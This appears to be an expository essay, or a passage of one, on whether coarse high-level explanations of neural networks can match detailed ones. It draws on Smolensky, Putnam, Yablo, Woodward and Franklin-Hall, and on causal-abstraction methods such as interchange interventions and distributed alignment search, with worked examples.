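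Classical mechanics also holds only approximately and within limits. Newton's formula for momentum, mass times velocity, gives a value about five parts in a billion too low for the Earth in its orbit, and 13% too low for a particle at half the speed of light. Stich called the theory false, and Smolensky agreed that it is false if taken literally. But it is true that the formula is right for planets to within one part in a million, which is a more modest claim. According to modern physics, planets exist but perfectly rigid bodies do not. The third premise is therefore false of some of the things that classical mechanics describes.

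The third premise is even less plausible in thermodynamics. The law that heat never flows by itself from a cold body to a hot one is only overwhelmingly probable, and small groups of molecules sometimes break it. Taken strictly, the law is false, but temperature is still real. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, themselves give temperature as a standard example of something that science explained in other terms but did not eliminate. In his reply to Stich, Smolensky pointed out that the theory that eliminated caloric also vindicated thermodynamics.

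These examples show that the things an approximate theory describes may or may not exist. For a network, the question is whether anything inside it does the job of the supposed symbol, and Stich thought nothing did. A programmer can make a symbolic program believe that the hippie did not touch the debutante by adding a "not" to one stored sentence. But retraining a network to change its answer alters weights throughout, and he expected that no identifiable group of units would represent the claim both before and after. He offered this as a general observation about networks and reported no measurements.

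Ramsey and colleagues made the requirement more specific. In everyday psychology, beliefs and desires are separate states. For example, Henry can forget that his keys are in the refrigerator and forget nothing else. Alice may have two reasons to go to the office, to send e-mail and to see her assistant, and it can be true that she went only for the second. A network's belief would need to be something that can be lost, or become active, separately from its other beliefs.

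The bracket model is a borderline case. When lists are short, its average functions similarly to a count, so one could describe the model as having an inaccurate counter or no counter. Stich was right that such decisions require judgment.

### The principle of approximate explanation

Smolensky answered both sides with what he called the principle of approximate explanation. If a lower-level theory implies that the laws of a higher-level theory hold approximately in certain circumstances, then the higher-level theory can approximately explain what happens in those circumstances. He added that for most such events, no other explanation will be available, because the exact one is too hard to work out.

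The lower-level theory has to imply the approximate law, so a good match is not enough. The rule "give the name that occurs once" agrees with GPT-2 small on about 99% of sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. By Smolensky's standard, the rule explains those answers only if the network's weights and activations show why it should hold, and for which sentences.

This standard is sensible, but it doesn't favor his position over its rivals. A defender of the Classical view can accept it, since a computer's electronics also make it follow its program only within a certain range of temperatures and voltages. An eliminativist can accept it too, because it allows approximate explanations in terms of things that don't exist, such as caloric. The kinetic theory implies that when hot and cold water mix, the heat lost by one nearly equals the heat gained by the other, just as if a fluid, caloric,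 had passed between them.

Smolensky's view differs from the Classical one on the source of the errors. An overheated computer departs from its program because it has broken down. The circuit network can give answers that violate Ohm's law while every unit is working normally, and the same equations explain both its correct answers and its mistakes. Experiments are needed to tell whether a given network is more like the computer or the circuit network.

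### Clark and Bechtel on higher levels

The philosopher Andy Clark defended higher-level descriptions because they group together networks whose weights differ. In *Associative Engines* (1993), he discussed NETtalk, a network that learned to turn written English into speech sounds. When its designers sorted its internal activity patterns by similarity, the patterns for vowels separated from those for consonants. Copies trained from different random starting weights ended up with different weights but a similar grouping. Someone who described each copy only by its weights would miss this similarity. This is a good reason to keep the higher-level description even when the lower-level one predicts more accurately. However, it supports whatever groups the analysis finds, which may not be the symbols of the older theories.

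William Bechtel objected to how both sides used the word "level". In *Levels of Description and Explanation in Cognitive Science* (1994), he proposed that a mechanism is at one level and its parts are at a lower one. For example, "pumps blood" describes a whole heart and "contract" describes its muscle cells, so the first isn't a rough version of the second. An account at either level can be exact or inexact. Bechtel doubted that either symbols or simple units were at the right level for explaining thought. His proposal avoids the assumption that higher-level accounts are less accurate, but it doesn't help with the bracket model, where "counts" and "averages" are rival descriptions of the same component.

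### Symbolic functions without symbolic steps

Smolensky went on to develop a way for networks to represent structure, partly in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. It combines a pattern for each item with a pattern for the role that the item plays. Let J and G be lists of numbers that represent John and the girl, and let a and b represent the roles of lover and loved. The network represents "John loves the girl" as

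S = J⊗a + G⊗b

where ⊗ means multiplying every number in the first list by every number in the second. The thought that the girl loves John is G⊗a + J⊗b, so a network that can represent one has everything it needs to represent the other.

To find out who the lover is, one can multiply S by a. If a has length 1, the result is

Sa = J + (a·b)G

where a·b measures the overlap between the two roles. With no overlap, the answer is exactly J. With an overlap of 0.1, it is J plus a tenth of G, which is close to John but contaminated by the girl. Smolensky had listed vanishing overlap among the limits in which a symbolic description becomes exact. In this example, one can also remove the error by multiplying S by a list chosen to cancel b. That method fails for some roles if there are more roles than numbers in each role's list, and the network then has to tolerate some interference.

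Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that J and G are not parts of S in the way words are parts of a sentence. The network contains only the sum, so only the sum can affect what happens next. Smolensky largely accepted this in his later work. In *Symbolic functions from neural computation* (2012), he described networks that compute functions of symbolic structures without operating on the symbols one by one. A simple case is the rule "exchange the lover and the loved". A single multiplication that swaps a and b applies this rule to S exactly, for any two people. The symbolic rule therefore describes exactly how the output depends on the input, even though the network never takes John out of one role and puts him in the other.

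## Whether more detail makes an explanation better

A network that swaps the lover and the loved with one multiplication follows a symbolic rule exactly. Someone who knows only the rule can predict the result as well as someone who knows every weight. Philosophers of science disagree about whether the person who knows the weights has the better explanation. Most of their examples are physical objects, brains and animals, but their arguments apply to anything people can describe in both coarse and fine detail.

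### The refinement argument

The case for detail has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To explain a behaviour is to show how a mechanism produces it.
2. An account that omits working parts of the mechanism shows this incompletely.
3. Adding the omitted parts therefore improves the explanation.

If this is right, a high-level account is an unfinished version of a more detailed one. Zhang and colleagues' work on GPT-2's errors fits the argument well, since the parts they restored to the circuit gave the sentence's object a role that the original account had missed. The first premise is also plausible. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of blood flow in the brain, which increases when people perform a mental task. Knowing this doesn't tell us how they perform it, because it leaves out how the brain's parts are organised.

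If every detail counts, the best explanation of a language model's answer is the full trace of its computation, which hardly anyone finds illuminating. Critics have accused Craver of holding that more details are always better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he denies this and points out that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists omit details for good practical reasons. But this defence suggests that the full trace would still be best for a reader with unlimited patience.

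Craver and David Kaplan gave a stronger reply in 2020, arguing that only relevant details improve an explanation. Craver had earlier written that good explanations of this kind describe "all and only" the relevant components (quoted in Baumgartner and Casini 2025, *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*). Craver and Kaplan add that relevance depends on a contrast. One could ask why GPT-2 wrote "Anna" rather than "Tom", or why it wrote a name rather than "the". An attention head that raises the probability of both names equally helps explain why the model wrote a name, but not why it wrote "Anna" rather than "Tom".

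Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited*, count something as relevant to a phenomenon if it is part of the mechanism responsible for it. Craver's test for this, mutual manipulability, is to change the part and see whether the behaviour changes, and to change the behaviour and see whether the part changes. An attention head passes if ablating it spoils the network's answers and its activation changes when the network starts on the task. A weight can pass only the first half of the test, because it stays the same whatever the network is doing. To check that no relevant part is missing, *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations* recommends simulating the proposed mechanism mathematically. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they run a circuit with the rest of the network ablated.

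These tests don't determine how finely to describe a relevant part. Ablation can show that the averaging channel in the bracket model matters, but not whether an explanation should give its exact activation or only the label "nested". Two people can therefore agree that relevant detail is good and still disagree about whether to include the numbers.

### Putnam's peg

In the 1970s the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that low-level detail can make an explanation worse. He imagined a board with a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch high, and a cubical peg 15/16 of an inch on each side. The peg passes through the square hole but not the round one. In principle, one could deduce this from the positions of all the particles in the peg and the board, and the laws that govern them. Putnam thought this would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all. The good explanation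 is that the peg and the board are rigid, and the peg's face is smaller than the square hole but has a diagonal of about 1.33 inches, which is wider than the round hole.

The geometrical explanation also works for a steel peg, a plastic peg, or any other rigid cube with sides between about 0.71 inches and one inch. Philosophers call it multiple realization when things with different low-level properties share a high-level one. Someone who explained each peg by its particles would need a new deduction for each peg and might never notice what the pegs have in common.

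The particles are still relevant to other questions, such as why the peg is rigid. A defender of detail can also object that Putnam has shown only that the geometrical explanation is more general, and that an explanation of this particular peg doesn't have to cover other pegs. The case for high-level explanation is stronger if it also works for a single event.

### Red and scarlet

Stephen Yablo argued in 1992 that a less detailed explanation can be better. In his example, a pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck at red targets and nothing else, and she pecks at a scarlet one. Yablo preferred to say that she pecked because the target was red, rather than because it was scarlet. He held that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning specific enough to bring it about and no more specific than that. Citing "scarlet" wrongly suggests that the shade mattered, although Sophie would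 have pecked at crimson too.

Philosophers disagree about how serious the fault is. According to *Proportionality* (2021), Yablo holds that the statement about scarlet is false. Woodward, in *Explanatory Autonomy* (2018), thinks Yablo did not make proportionality a condition of truth. Woodward himself regards the statement as true but less informative. On his theory of causation, one variable causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. Changing the target from scarlet to blue would stop Sophie pecking, so its being scarlet made a difference. But the statement leaves out whether she would peck at other shades of red.

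To see what is missing, we have to specify the alternatives to "scarlet". The table shows what someone could predict about Sophie from three descriptions of the target.

| Target | What Sophie does | Red or not red | Scarlet or not scarlet | Scarlet or cyan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | Pecks | Pecks | Pecks | Pecks |
| Crimson | Pecks | Pecks | Unclear | Not covered |
| Cyan | Doesn't peck | Doesn't peck | Unclear | Doesn't peck |
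| Green | Doesn't peck | Doesn't peck | Unclear | Not covered |

Under Woodward's version of proportionality, we should prefer, other things being equal, the explanation that more fully represents how the effect depends on its causes. "Red or not red" is the best explanation in the table by this standard. But a complete list of shades, showing which ones Sophie pecks at, would be equally good, because it represents the same dependence, even though it is needlessly long. Woodward concludes that proportionality permits the coarse description but doesn't require it.

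Whether more detail helps also depends on which effect we want to explain. If Sophie pecked harder at brighter reds, "red" would still explain why she pecked, but we would need the shade to explain how hard she pecked.

### Conditional irrelevance

According to Woodward, a coarse description is good enough when it meets a condition he calls conditional irrelevance. This condition holds when, once the high-level value is fixed, further changes at the low level make no difference to the effect. For example, once the target is red, changing the shade of red makes no difference to whether Sophie pecks.

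In symbols, let y be a low-level state, and let E(y) be the effect that follows if someone sets the system to that state. Let τ be the alignment map, the rule that says which low-level states count as which high-level values. The low-level variables are irrelevant to E, given the high-level ones, if:

1. Some intervention on the high-level variables changes E.
2. Some intervention on the low-level variables changes E.
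3. For any two low-level states y and y′, if τ(y) = τ(y′), then E(y) = E(y′).

The third condition holds exactly when there is a function g such that

E(y) = g(τ(y))

for every y. In other words, someone who knows only the high-level value can work out the effect. For Sophie, τ sorts the shades into red and not red, and g assigns pecking to red and not pecking to everything else.

This is a much stronger requirement than multiple realization, which needs only two different low-level states with the same high-level value. For example, many combinations of speeds for the two balls on a spring give the same centre-of-mass speed, but the separate speeds still matter if drag affects the balls unequally.

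Conditional irrelevance also gives a reason to prefer "averages" to "counts" in the bracket model, because the length of the list still affects the output when the count is fixed, but not when the average is fixed.

Woodward admits that perfect conditional irrelevance may be uncommon. It may fail for a few rare low-level states or hold only within a certain range. He thinks scientists can still use the high-level explanation in such cases but should add the low-level variables that continue to matter. He expects many explanations in psychology to improve if they include some neurobiology, but not particle physics. The same policy would favour adding the object's role to the account of GPT-2's errors without adding every weight.

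There is also no guarantee that suitable high-level variables exist. Woodward cites the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who observed that we can model a bulldozer without modelling its quarks only because events at very different scales happen to be largely separate. They called the alternative "model chaos". Training doesn't obviously produce a similar separation in neural networks, so researchers have to look for it one behaviour at a time.

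### Better, or only as good

Conditional irrelevance shows that a high-level explanation can be as good as a low-level one. Woodward does not claim that it is better, and he adds that we can compare only explanations that someone can produce. In the mid-1950s Richard Feynman said he didn't understand superconductivity, the flow of electricity without resistance, although he had helped to create the theory that describes how electrons behave. An explanation presumably followed from that theory in principle, but nobody had one until John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer worked out what superconductivity depends on.

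This part of Woodward's argument is weaker for neural networks. Nobody can calculate the stock market from particle physics, but anyone with the weights can calculate a network's output, then change an activation and calculate it again. The low-level explanation is therefore more available in practice than Feynman's was. But a trace of one run doesn't show which changes would have altered the answer. Researchers need further runs to find that out, and a good high-level account would summarise the results.

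### Franklin-Hall's objection

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that proportionality doesn't select the high-level explanations that scientists actually give. She criticizes an earlier version of Woodward's principle, which required different values of the cause to go with different values of the effect. The variable "scarlet or cyan" meets this requirement, since Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan. Anyone can construct a similar variable for any event by using the exact state that occurred as one value and any exact state that would have led to a different outcome as the other.

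A single interchange intervention, such as the swap that turned "Berlin" into "Paris", gives this kind of evidence. It compares two exact patterns of activation and does not show what effect other patterns would have.

Franklin-Hall argues against the obvious repair, requiring that the variable cover all the possibilities, because it leads to explanations that are much too general. Suppose Sophie would also peck if someone gave her food, tickled her chin or stimulated her cerebellum with electricity. The variable "red target, food, tickling or stimulation, as opposed to none of these" covers more possibilities than "red or not red". By the same reasoning, we should explain a shortage of rabbits by "foxes, flood, hunters, influenza or an earthquake" rather than by an increase in foxes. No ecologist would accept that explanation, because it gives so little information about what happened.

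She also considers favouring stable relationships, which hold under a wide range of background conditions. Red targets make Sophie peck only if there is enough light, and each of the other causes needs its own conditions, so the combined variable seems less stable. But we can build the conditions into the variable, so that its two values become "one of the complete circumstances in which Sophie pecks" and "any other circumstance". This variable covers every possibility and has no exceptions, but it is almost completely uninformative.

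The formula for conditional irrelevance has the same weakness. If τ sorts a network's internal states by the output they lead to, the third condition is true whatever the network does. The resulting explanation is accurate but useless, for example "The model wrote a double bracket because it was in a state that leads to a double bracket."

Woodward replies that his revised principle compares explanations, so it favours "red or not red" over "scarlet or cyan" because it represents more of what Sophie does. On the longer list of causes, he argues that the target's colour and tickling should be separate variables because an experimenter can change the colour and tickle the pigeon independently. A blindfold would block the effect of red targets but not the effect of tickling, and an explanation with a single combined variable can't represent this.

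Franklin-Hall had anticipated the use of several variables. She argues that once we allow a network of causes, we can describe each cause as finely as we like, and that we can answer still more questions by describing the mechanism between cause and effect. Woodward can accept much of this, since he claims only that high-level explanations are sometimes no worse than more detailed ones. His reply deals well with causes that work through separate pathways, but it doesn't show that "red" is better than a complete list of shades.

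Franklin-Hall suggests that we need a further restriction on variables and discusses two candidates. One is to allow only natural properties, but she doubts that philosophers can identify these without copying the scientists' choices. The other, from John Campbell, is to prefer variables that we can control. We can change people's behaviour more easily by talking to them than by altering their neurons, which favours psychological explanations. Campbell's criterion wouldn't help much with neural networks, because a researcher can set any single activation at will.

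### Abstraction in mechanistic explanation

Some philosophers who think that explanations describe mechanisms also defend abstraction. Arnon Levy and William Bechtel argued in 2013 that leaving out the details of the parts can make it easier to see how the parts are organised. One of their examples is a pattern of connections found in many cells. Protein X switches on the production of protein Y, and the cell produces protein Z only when both are present. Because Y takes time to build up, a brief burst of X has no effect on Z.

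The delay is easy to calculate in a simple model. Suppose that Y approaches its maximum level as

Y(t) = Y_max(1 − e^(−kt))

and that the cell starts to make Z when Y reaches half its maximum. This happens at t = (ln 2)/k. If k is 0.02 per minute, X has to last for about 35 minutes, so the cell ignores a ten-minute burst. The chemistry of the proteins matters to the delay only through k and the threshold. An explanation that gives the connections, the rate and the threshold has omitted most of the chemistry but no working part of the delay.

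Worth Boone and Gualtiero Piccinini went further in 2016, arguing that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation normally involves abstraction. Scientists usually explain general phenomena, such as a kind of memory found across animals that differ in many small ways. An explanation of what the animals share should describe the parts and organisation responsible for it and leave out the rest. This is compatible with the refinement argument if "working parts" means the parts that make a difference to the phenomenon.

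It is harder to say how closely a model has to match the system it explains. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) argue that some artificial networks used as models of animal vision describe mechanisms in the brain. They set two requirements. The description must be abstract but "runnable", meaning detailed enough to compute behaviour. Researchers should also match the model to a brain by the same principles they use to match one animal's brain to another's.

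Comparing animals is a sensible way to decide which details are relevant. If two brains do the same thing in the same way, a model of what they share doesn't need to reproduce the details in which they differ. The requirement that an explanation be runnable also counts against "a state that leads to a double bracket", which gives no way to compute whether the network is in that state. Running the whole network would give the answer, but that would no longer be a high-level description.

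### Two networks with different weights

The same comparison applies to artificial networks. Suppose that networks A and B started training from different random weights and both learned to find the distance between two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Let r(z) equal z when z is positive and zero otherwise. The networks compute:

A: r(x₁ − x₂) + r(x₂ − x₁)

B: ½r(2x₂ − 2x₁) + ⅓r(3x₁ − 3x₂)

Given the inputs 7 and 4, the two units in A have activations 3 and 0, those in B have activations 0 and 9, and both networks output 3. The same description fits both networks. Each computes how far each number exceeds the other, replaces a negative result with zero, and adds the two results. The alignment map differs because the amount by which x₁ exceeds x₂ is the first unit's activation in A and a third of the second unit's activation in B.

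A defender of refinement will say that the weights are working parts. If we change only the ⅓ in B to ½, the answer rises from 3 to 4.5. An account of how B gets from 7 and 4 to 3 is incomplete if it omits that one unit triples the difference and the next step divides the result by three.

A defender of high-level explanation will point out that the tripling and the division cancel. We could replace 3 and ⅓ by 5 and ⅕, or by any other positive number and its reciprocal, without changing B's answer to any question. Given the high-level description, the choice of pair is irrelevant to the output. Someone who knew only the two lists of weights would still have to discover that A and B work in the same way, even though the lists contain all the information needed to do so.

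Craver and Kaplan's appeal to contrasts settles much of the disagreement. If we ask why B answered 3 rather than 5, it matters that the weights cancel, but not which particular pair they are. If we ask why B is more sensitive than A to rounding, we need the weights themselves. Rounded to one decimal place, the ⅓ becomes 0.3 and B answers 2.7, while A still answers 3. The weights also matter to explaining how training from different random starts led to different networks.

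Real networks seldom match so neatly. The 30 networks that learned to tell odd from even stored the answer in different numbers of units, which didn't affect their accuracy but could matter if a unit failed. If two networks agree on ordinary inputs but make different mistakes on unusual ones, some differences between their weights are relevant to those mistakes, which an account of what the networks share cannot explain.

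## Exact abstraction between causal models

Woodward's condition of conditional irrelevance concerns one effect at a time, such as whether Sophie pecks. A high-level account of a neural network usually has several variables that affect one another, and each should correspond to something in the network. Causal abstraction, a theory researchers have developed since 2017, defines an exact match between such an account and a network. It requires interventions on the account and on the network to have matching effects.

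### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables together with a mechanism for each one, meaning a rule that gives its value from the values of other variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the example of a circuit with four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each of which is 0 or 1. Three gates calculate the remaining variables:

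- B₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise.
- B₂ is 1 if A₃ = A₄, and 0 otherwise.
- C is 1 if B₁ = B₂, and 0 otherwise.

The circuit solves the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists use to study abstract thought in infants and animals. The task is to say whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one.

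An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a fixed value. For example, if we fix B₂ at 1, A₃ and A₄ no longer affect anything, and C indicates only whether A₁ equals A₂. Choosing the inputs is also an intervention.

A neural network is a causal model too. Its variables are its inputs and activations, and its mechanisms are the weighted sums and fixed functions that compute the activations. Because the network and the circuit are both causal models, we can ask whether one matches the other.

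### Exact transformation

Let L be a low-level model, such as a network, and H a high-level one, such as the circuit. The alignment map τ turns a complete state of L into a state of H. A second map, ω, turns interventions on L into interventions on H. Then H is an exact transformation of L if

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i in some chosen set. Here Lᵢ is the low-level model after the intervention, and Run gives the values that all the variables then take. To get the left side, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. To get the right side, we translate the intervention and run only the circuit. The two results have to be identical.

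Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues introduced the definition in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017). They stated it for models with random inputs, so the two sides were sets of probabilities. They also required ω to preserve the order of interventions. For example, removing one light bulb from a room is part of removing two, so the high-level version of the smaller intervention must be part of the high-level version of the larger one.

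Their example of a failed match is total cholesterol, which is the sum of LDL and HDL. Some studies found that raising the total increased heart disease, and others found the opposite. According to the medical consensus they cite, LDL is harmful and HDL is protective. A diet that adds 20 units of LDL and a diet that adds 20 units of HDL therefore raise the total equally but have opposite effects on the heart. The total accurately summarizes what is in the blood, but raising it by 20 has no definite effect on the heart, so no model in which the total is the only cause can match both diets.

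Rubenstein and colleagues also proved that a chain of exact transformations is itself exact, so errors can't build up from one level to the next. If a program exactly matches the processor that runs it, and a simpler flow chart exactly matches the program, then the flow chart exactly matches the processor.

### Differences that the definition can hide

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, objected that one model can be an exact transformation of another even when the two differ in important ways. One reason is that a causal link may not show up in the probabilities. Suppose that half of all patients recover only if they take a drug, and the other half recover only if they don't. In a trial, 50% of treated patients and 50% of untreated patients recover. A model in which the drug does nothing and a random half of patients recover gives the same probabilities under every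 intervention. It is therefore an exact transformation of the true model, even though in the true model the drug determines whether each patient recovers. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes a similar case, in which the high-level model lacks a causal link but still meets the definition.

The other reason is that the definition lets people choose ω separately from τ, so they can pair a low-level intervention with a largely unrelated high-level one.

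Beckers and Halpern proposed a series of stricter definitions. In a uniform transformation, the match must be possible whatever the low-level probabilities are. This excludes the model of the useless drug, which would fail if every patient needed treatment. In what they call an abstraction, τ determines ω, so a low-level intervention counts as "setting B₁ to 0" only if it leads to the states that τ maps to B₁ = 0. A strong abstraction must also cover every intervention on the high-level variables.

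The problem with probabilities is less pressing for an ordinary trained network, which always computes the same activations for the same input. The freedom to choose maps matters more, because anyone looking for an algorithm in a network has to decide which activations represent the algorithm's variables.

### Grouping variables

Beckers and Halpern's strictest definition, and the one they expected to be most useful, is constructive abstraction. It requires each high-level variable to have its own group of low-level variables, with no overlap between groups, and τ to compute the high-level variable's value from that group alone. Some low-level variables may belong to no group.

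In one example, an election has 99 voters in three groups of 33. A coarser model replaces the individual votes in each group with the total in favour. If we fix all 33 votes in a group, with 20 in favour, we set that group's total to 20. If we fix only one person's vote, the total still depends on the other 32, so this intervention has no counterpart in the coarser model.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) show in *Causal Abstraction* that any alignment of this kind combines three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one value. They call the result "lossy" but still accurate, as an abstraction should be.

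### A network that matches the circuit

Geiger, Harding and Icard designed a small network by hand to match the three-gate circuit. It has four inputs, two layers of four hidden units, and one output. As before, r(z) is z when z is positive and zero otherwise. The first hidden layer computes

h₁ = r(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = r(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = r(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = r(x₄ − x₃)

Let a = h₁ + h₂, which is the distance between x₁ and x₂, and let b = h₃ + h₄, which is the distance between x₃ and x₄. The second hidden layer computes r(a − b), r(b − a), a and b. The output unit adds the first two of these and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

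y = r(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

An output of zero means "same" and a positive output means "different". The minus sign is essential because if the output unit added 0.99(a + b) instead, two mismatched pairs would give 1.98, and the network would wrongly classify them as "different".

The alignment map pairs each input xᵢ with Aᵢ. It pairs h₁ and h₂ with B₁, which is 1 if the two activations are equal and 0 otherwise. It pairs h₃ and h₄ with B₂ in the same way. The output y corresponds to C, which is 1 when y is zero. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the circuit, so the map reduces thirteen variables to seven.

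The table shows two ordinary runs and an interchange intervention. For the intervention, we give the network the input (1, 0, 1, 0) but overwrite h₃ and h₄ with their values from the run on (1, 0, 1, 1). In the circuit, this means setting B₂ to 1.

| Run | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | y | Network's answer | B₁, B₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | Same | 0, 0 | 1 |
| Input (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | Different | 0, 1 | 0 |
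| Input (1, 0, 1, 0) with h₃ and h₄ overwritten | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | Different | 0, 1 | 0 |

The answers agree in all three examples. That doesn't prove an exact match, but this network is small enough to check completely. When the inputs are 0 or 1, each pair of units in the first layer can have only the activations (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1). The first pattern means the inputs match, and the other two mean they differ. An interchange intervention can only replace one of these patterns with another. So a and b are always 0 or 1, and y is 0 if they are equal and 0.01 if they aren't, as the third gate requires.

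The match holds only for activations that real inputs can produce. Suppose x₃ and x₄ are equal and someone sets both h₁ and h₂ to 5. Because h₁ and h₂ are equal, the rule for B₁ would classify the first pair as matching, and the circuit would output "same". But y would be 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which means "different". No binary input gives h₁ and h₂ the value 5, and Geiger, Harding and Icard leave the alignment map undefined in such cases. Beckers and Halpern's original definition was stricter because it required the map to cover every low-level state.

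### Changing the variables before grouping them

Neurons in trained networks seldom have such neatly separate roles. A translation allows for this by describing the low-level model with a different set of variables, and it must be reversible so that no information is lost. For example, a position given as distances north and east can be converted to distances north-east and north-west, and back.

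Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the idea with a network that answers "yes" only if two inputs, p and q, are both 1. Its two hidden neurons have the activations

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and it answers "yes" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. Suppose our hypothesis is that h₁ stores p and h₂ stores q. We run the network on p = 0 and q = 1, which gives activations of −0.34 and 0.94, and then overwrite h₁ with 0.60, its value when both inputs are 1. If the hypothesis were right, the network would now answer "yes". But the activations add up to only 1.54, so it answers "no".

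The hypothesis fails because the weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, which mixes p and q in both neurons. We can undo the rotation by defining two new variables:

g₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂

g₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂

Apart from rounding, g₁ equals p and g₂ equals q. If we overwrite g₁ rather than h₁ and convert back to neuron activations, we get 0.60 and 1.28. These sum to 1.88, and the network outputs "yes". The network did store p and q separately, but the swap had to change both neurons.

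Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues extended the theory to cover interventions like this one. In the earlier definitions, an intervention fixed the value of a whole variable. Fixing g₁ while leaving g₂ free changes the rule that determines each neuron's value, but it doesn't fix either value, because both still depend partly on q. The extended theory therefore allows an intervention to change a variable's mechanism as well as replace it with a fixed value.

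### A trained network on the same task

Geiger, Wu and colleagues used rotations to test whether networks that had learned hierarchical equality implement the three-gate algorithm. They trained networks with three layers of 16 or 32 neurons on 1.92 million examples, representing each object as a random vector. The trained networks were always correct, even on objects that were not in the training data.

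The researchers had no way of knowing which rotation to use, so they invented a method for learning one, distributed alignment search. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the network on a base input and on one or more source inputs.
2. Rotate the activations of one layer, overwrite some of the resulting variables with their values from the source runs, and rotate back.
3. Finish the run and compare the answer with the circuit's answer after the corresponding interchange intervention.
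4. Adjust the rotation so that the answers agree more often, without changing the network's weights.

For each hypothesis, they used 640,000 examples to learn the rotation. They also looked for groups of neurons that would serve as B₁ and B₂ without any rotation. The table shows how often the network and the circuit agreed when the intervention was on the first layer. Guessing would give about 0.50.

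| How the researchers chose the variables | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Learned rotation, 16 neurons | 1.00 |
| Learned rotation, 32 neurons | 0.99 |
| Groups of neurons closest to a learned rotation | 0.73 |
| Best groups of neurons found by direct search | 0.60 |

The highest scores came from assigning half of the rotated variables to each pair of objects, but one variable per pair still scored 0.88 in the smaller network. In the second layer, the best score was only 0.67, which suggests that the network had already begun to combine the two comparisons.

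Geiger, Wu and colleagues also tested a rival account, in which the network stores the identity of the first object and computes the rest at the end. This account gives the right answer to every question, so the network's ordinary outputs can't rule it out. But after interventions on the first layer, its predictions matched the network's outputs at most 52% of the time. The researchers also failed to extract the first object's identity from the variables that carried the first pair's relation. The network seems to have stored the fact that two objects matched, separately from what the objects were.

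This is good evidence for the three-gate account, though it is weaker than the proof for the hand-built network. The scores are the best of three attempts to learn a rotation, measured on the same examples used to learn it. The direct search tried only blocks of neighbouring neurons, so some scattered group might score higher than 0.60. The researchers estimated that trying every group in the larger network would take about 600 million seconds, or 19 years. As a control, they applied the method to untrained networks. It could not raise agreement in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

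The result is relevant to the 1988 dispute. The best match involves patterns spread over many neurons, as Smolensky expected, but the network also appears to implement a symbolic system, as Fodor and Pylyshyn thought possible. However, hierarchical equality is a very simple task with an obvious symbolic solution.

The method gave a more ambiguous result for BERT, a language model tested on pairs of sentences such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and "A man is talking to someone in a car". The first sentence implies the second because every taxi is a car. Interventions on BERT's ninth layer agreed perfectly with an algorithm that stores whether one word implies the other. However, the variables that carried this relation could be split almost perfectly into one set for each word, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues concluded that the layer stores the two words. Because the words determine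 the relation, an algorithm that stores only the relation can match the effects of interventions perfectly even if the network hasn't yet worked out the relation at that layer.

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a later version of the method that also learns how many rotated variables to assign to each part of an algorithm. The paper applies it to Alpaca, a much larger language model.

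### "No computation without abstraction"

Geiger, Harding and Icard propose, as a general requirement, that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system, possibly one that changes nothing. They call this principle "no computation without abstraction", echoing Jerry Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation". The hand-built network meets the requirement as it stands, and the trained one appears to meet it after a rotation.

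They present the principle as a necessary condition, and one of their examples shows why it may not be sufficient. In this example, D₁ records whether the first two inputs of a circuit match, D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies D₂. Nothing depends on D₁. But if we define B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise, these new variables obey the rules of the three-gate circuit, and the translation is reversible.

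Setting B₁ to 0 in this circuit requires fixing D₁ at 0 and giving D₂ a new rule, so that it computes whether A₃ and A₄ differ. This seems more like rebuilding the circuit than setting one of its variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge the strong intuition that such a circuit doesn't really follow the three-gate algorithm. A rotation is a much simpler translation, but the principle allows translations of any complexity, which critics argue makes it far too easy to satisfy.

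### Why added detail can't reduce the error

If a high-level account is an exact abstraction, low-level detail can't make its predictions more accurate, because the two sides of the equation are already equal. Someone who learns that h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, rather than the other way round, knows more about the hand-built network but predicts the same answer. This detail helps answer other questions, such as which of the two inputs was larger, and a defender of the refinement argument can still say that it makes the explanation more complete.

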